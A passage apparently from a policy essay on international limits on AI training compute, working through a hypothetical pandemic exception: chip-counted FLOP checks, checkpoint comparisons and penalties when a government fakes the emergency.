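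The share of compute used under exceptions is easy to calculate from the chips' counts. If developers carried out 50 training runs at the ordinary limit in a year, one pandemic grant would add about 4 per cent to the total. Nobody knows at what share the limit stops being effective, but the Norwegian hospitals, where staff overrode the restrictions on half of the records, were far past that point.

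Plans that predate the emergency are the hardest sign to interpret. Public laboratories ought to have their training code ready years before an outbreak, but a defence ministry that requested money for the same run as a weapons project in last year's budget may be using the emergency as a pretext. Reviewers should therefore see the applicant's budget requests and chip orders from before the emergency.

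Frequent use can also mean that the applicants are honest and the rule is bad, as it was in the Norwegian hospitals.

### Reviewing the pandemic run

Suppose the laboratories had received their grant on 18 January 2020 and finished on 17 February. The permission would have lapsed on 22 February, after 35 days, and the final report would have been due on 22 May. The chips counted 2.04 × 10^24 FLOP, including some work repeated after a breakdown, which is within the permitted 2.1 × 10^24. Seven of the 40 spare chips replaced broken ones. Outgoing data stayed under the cap. Health records from China, Thailand and Japan confirm that the trigger had been met by 16 January.

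The reviewers would then try to find out whether exceeding the limit had been worth it. The laboratories could have saved a copy of the model halfway through training, at the ordinary limit of about 10^24 FLOP. Reviewers would give both versions the same tasks, such as predicting which mutations later spread. The comparison would slightly favour the finished model, because developers usually adjust the last part of a run to get the best result, and the halfway copy would have missed that stage. But if the two performed almost equally well, the next applicant would find it much harder to justify an exception. The laboratories would not need to renew the exception to adapt the finished model to new variants.

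Suppose the claim was false. The applicant's government had persuaded two allies to report infections, and all the samples came from one of its own laboratories. No hospital in the three countries had treated a patient. If inspectors discovered this on 28 January, the technical body would withhold the next weekly permission, and the chips would stop on 1 February while the run was still below the ordinary limit.

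If the truth came out only in April, the model would already exist. The other parties would refuse to open the stored copy, and inspectors would supervise deletion of the copy on the 50 listed chips. The applicant would lose its emergency allowance for five years and lend its cluster to the others for 30 days. Reports from the two allied governments would not count towards a trigger until an outside laboratory had tested the samples. The two approvers who signed would face no penalty unless they had known of the plan.
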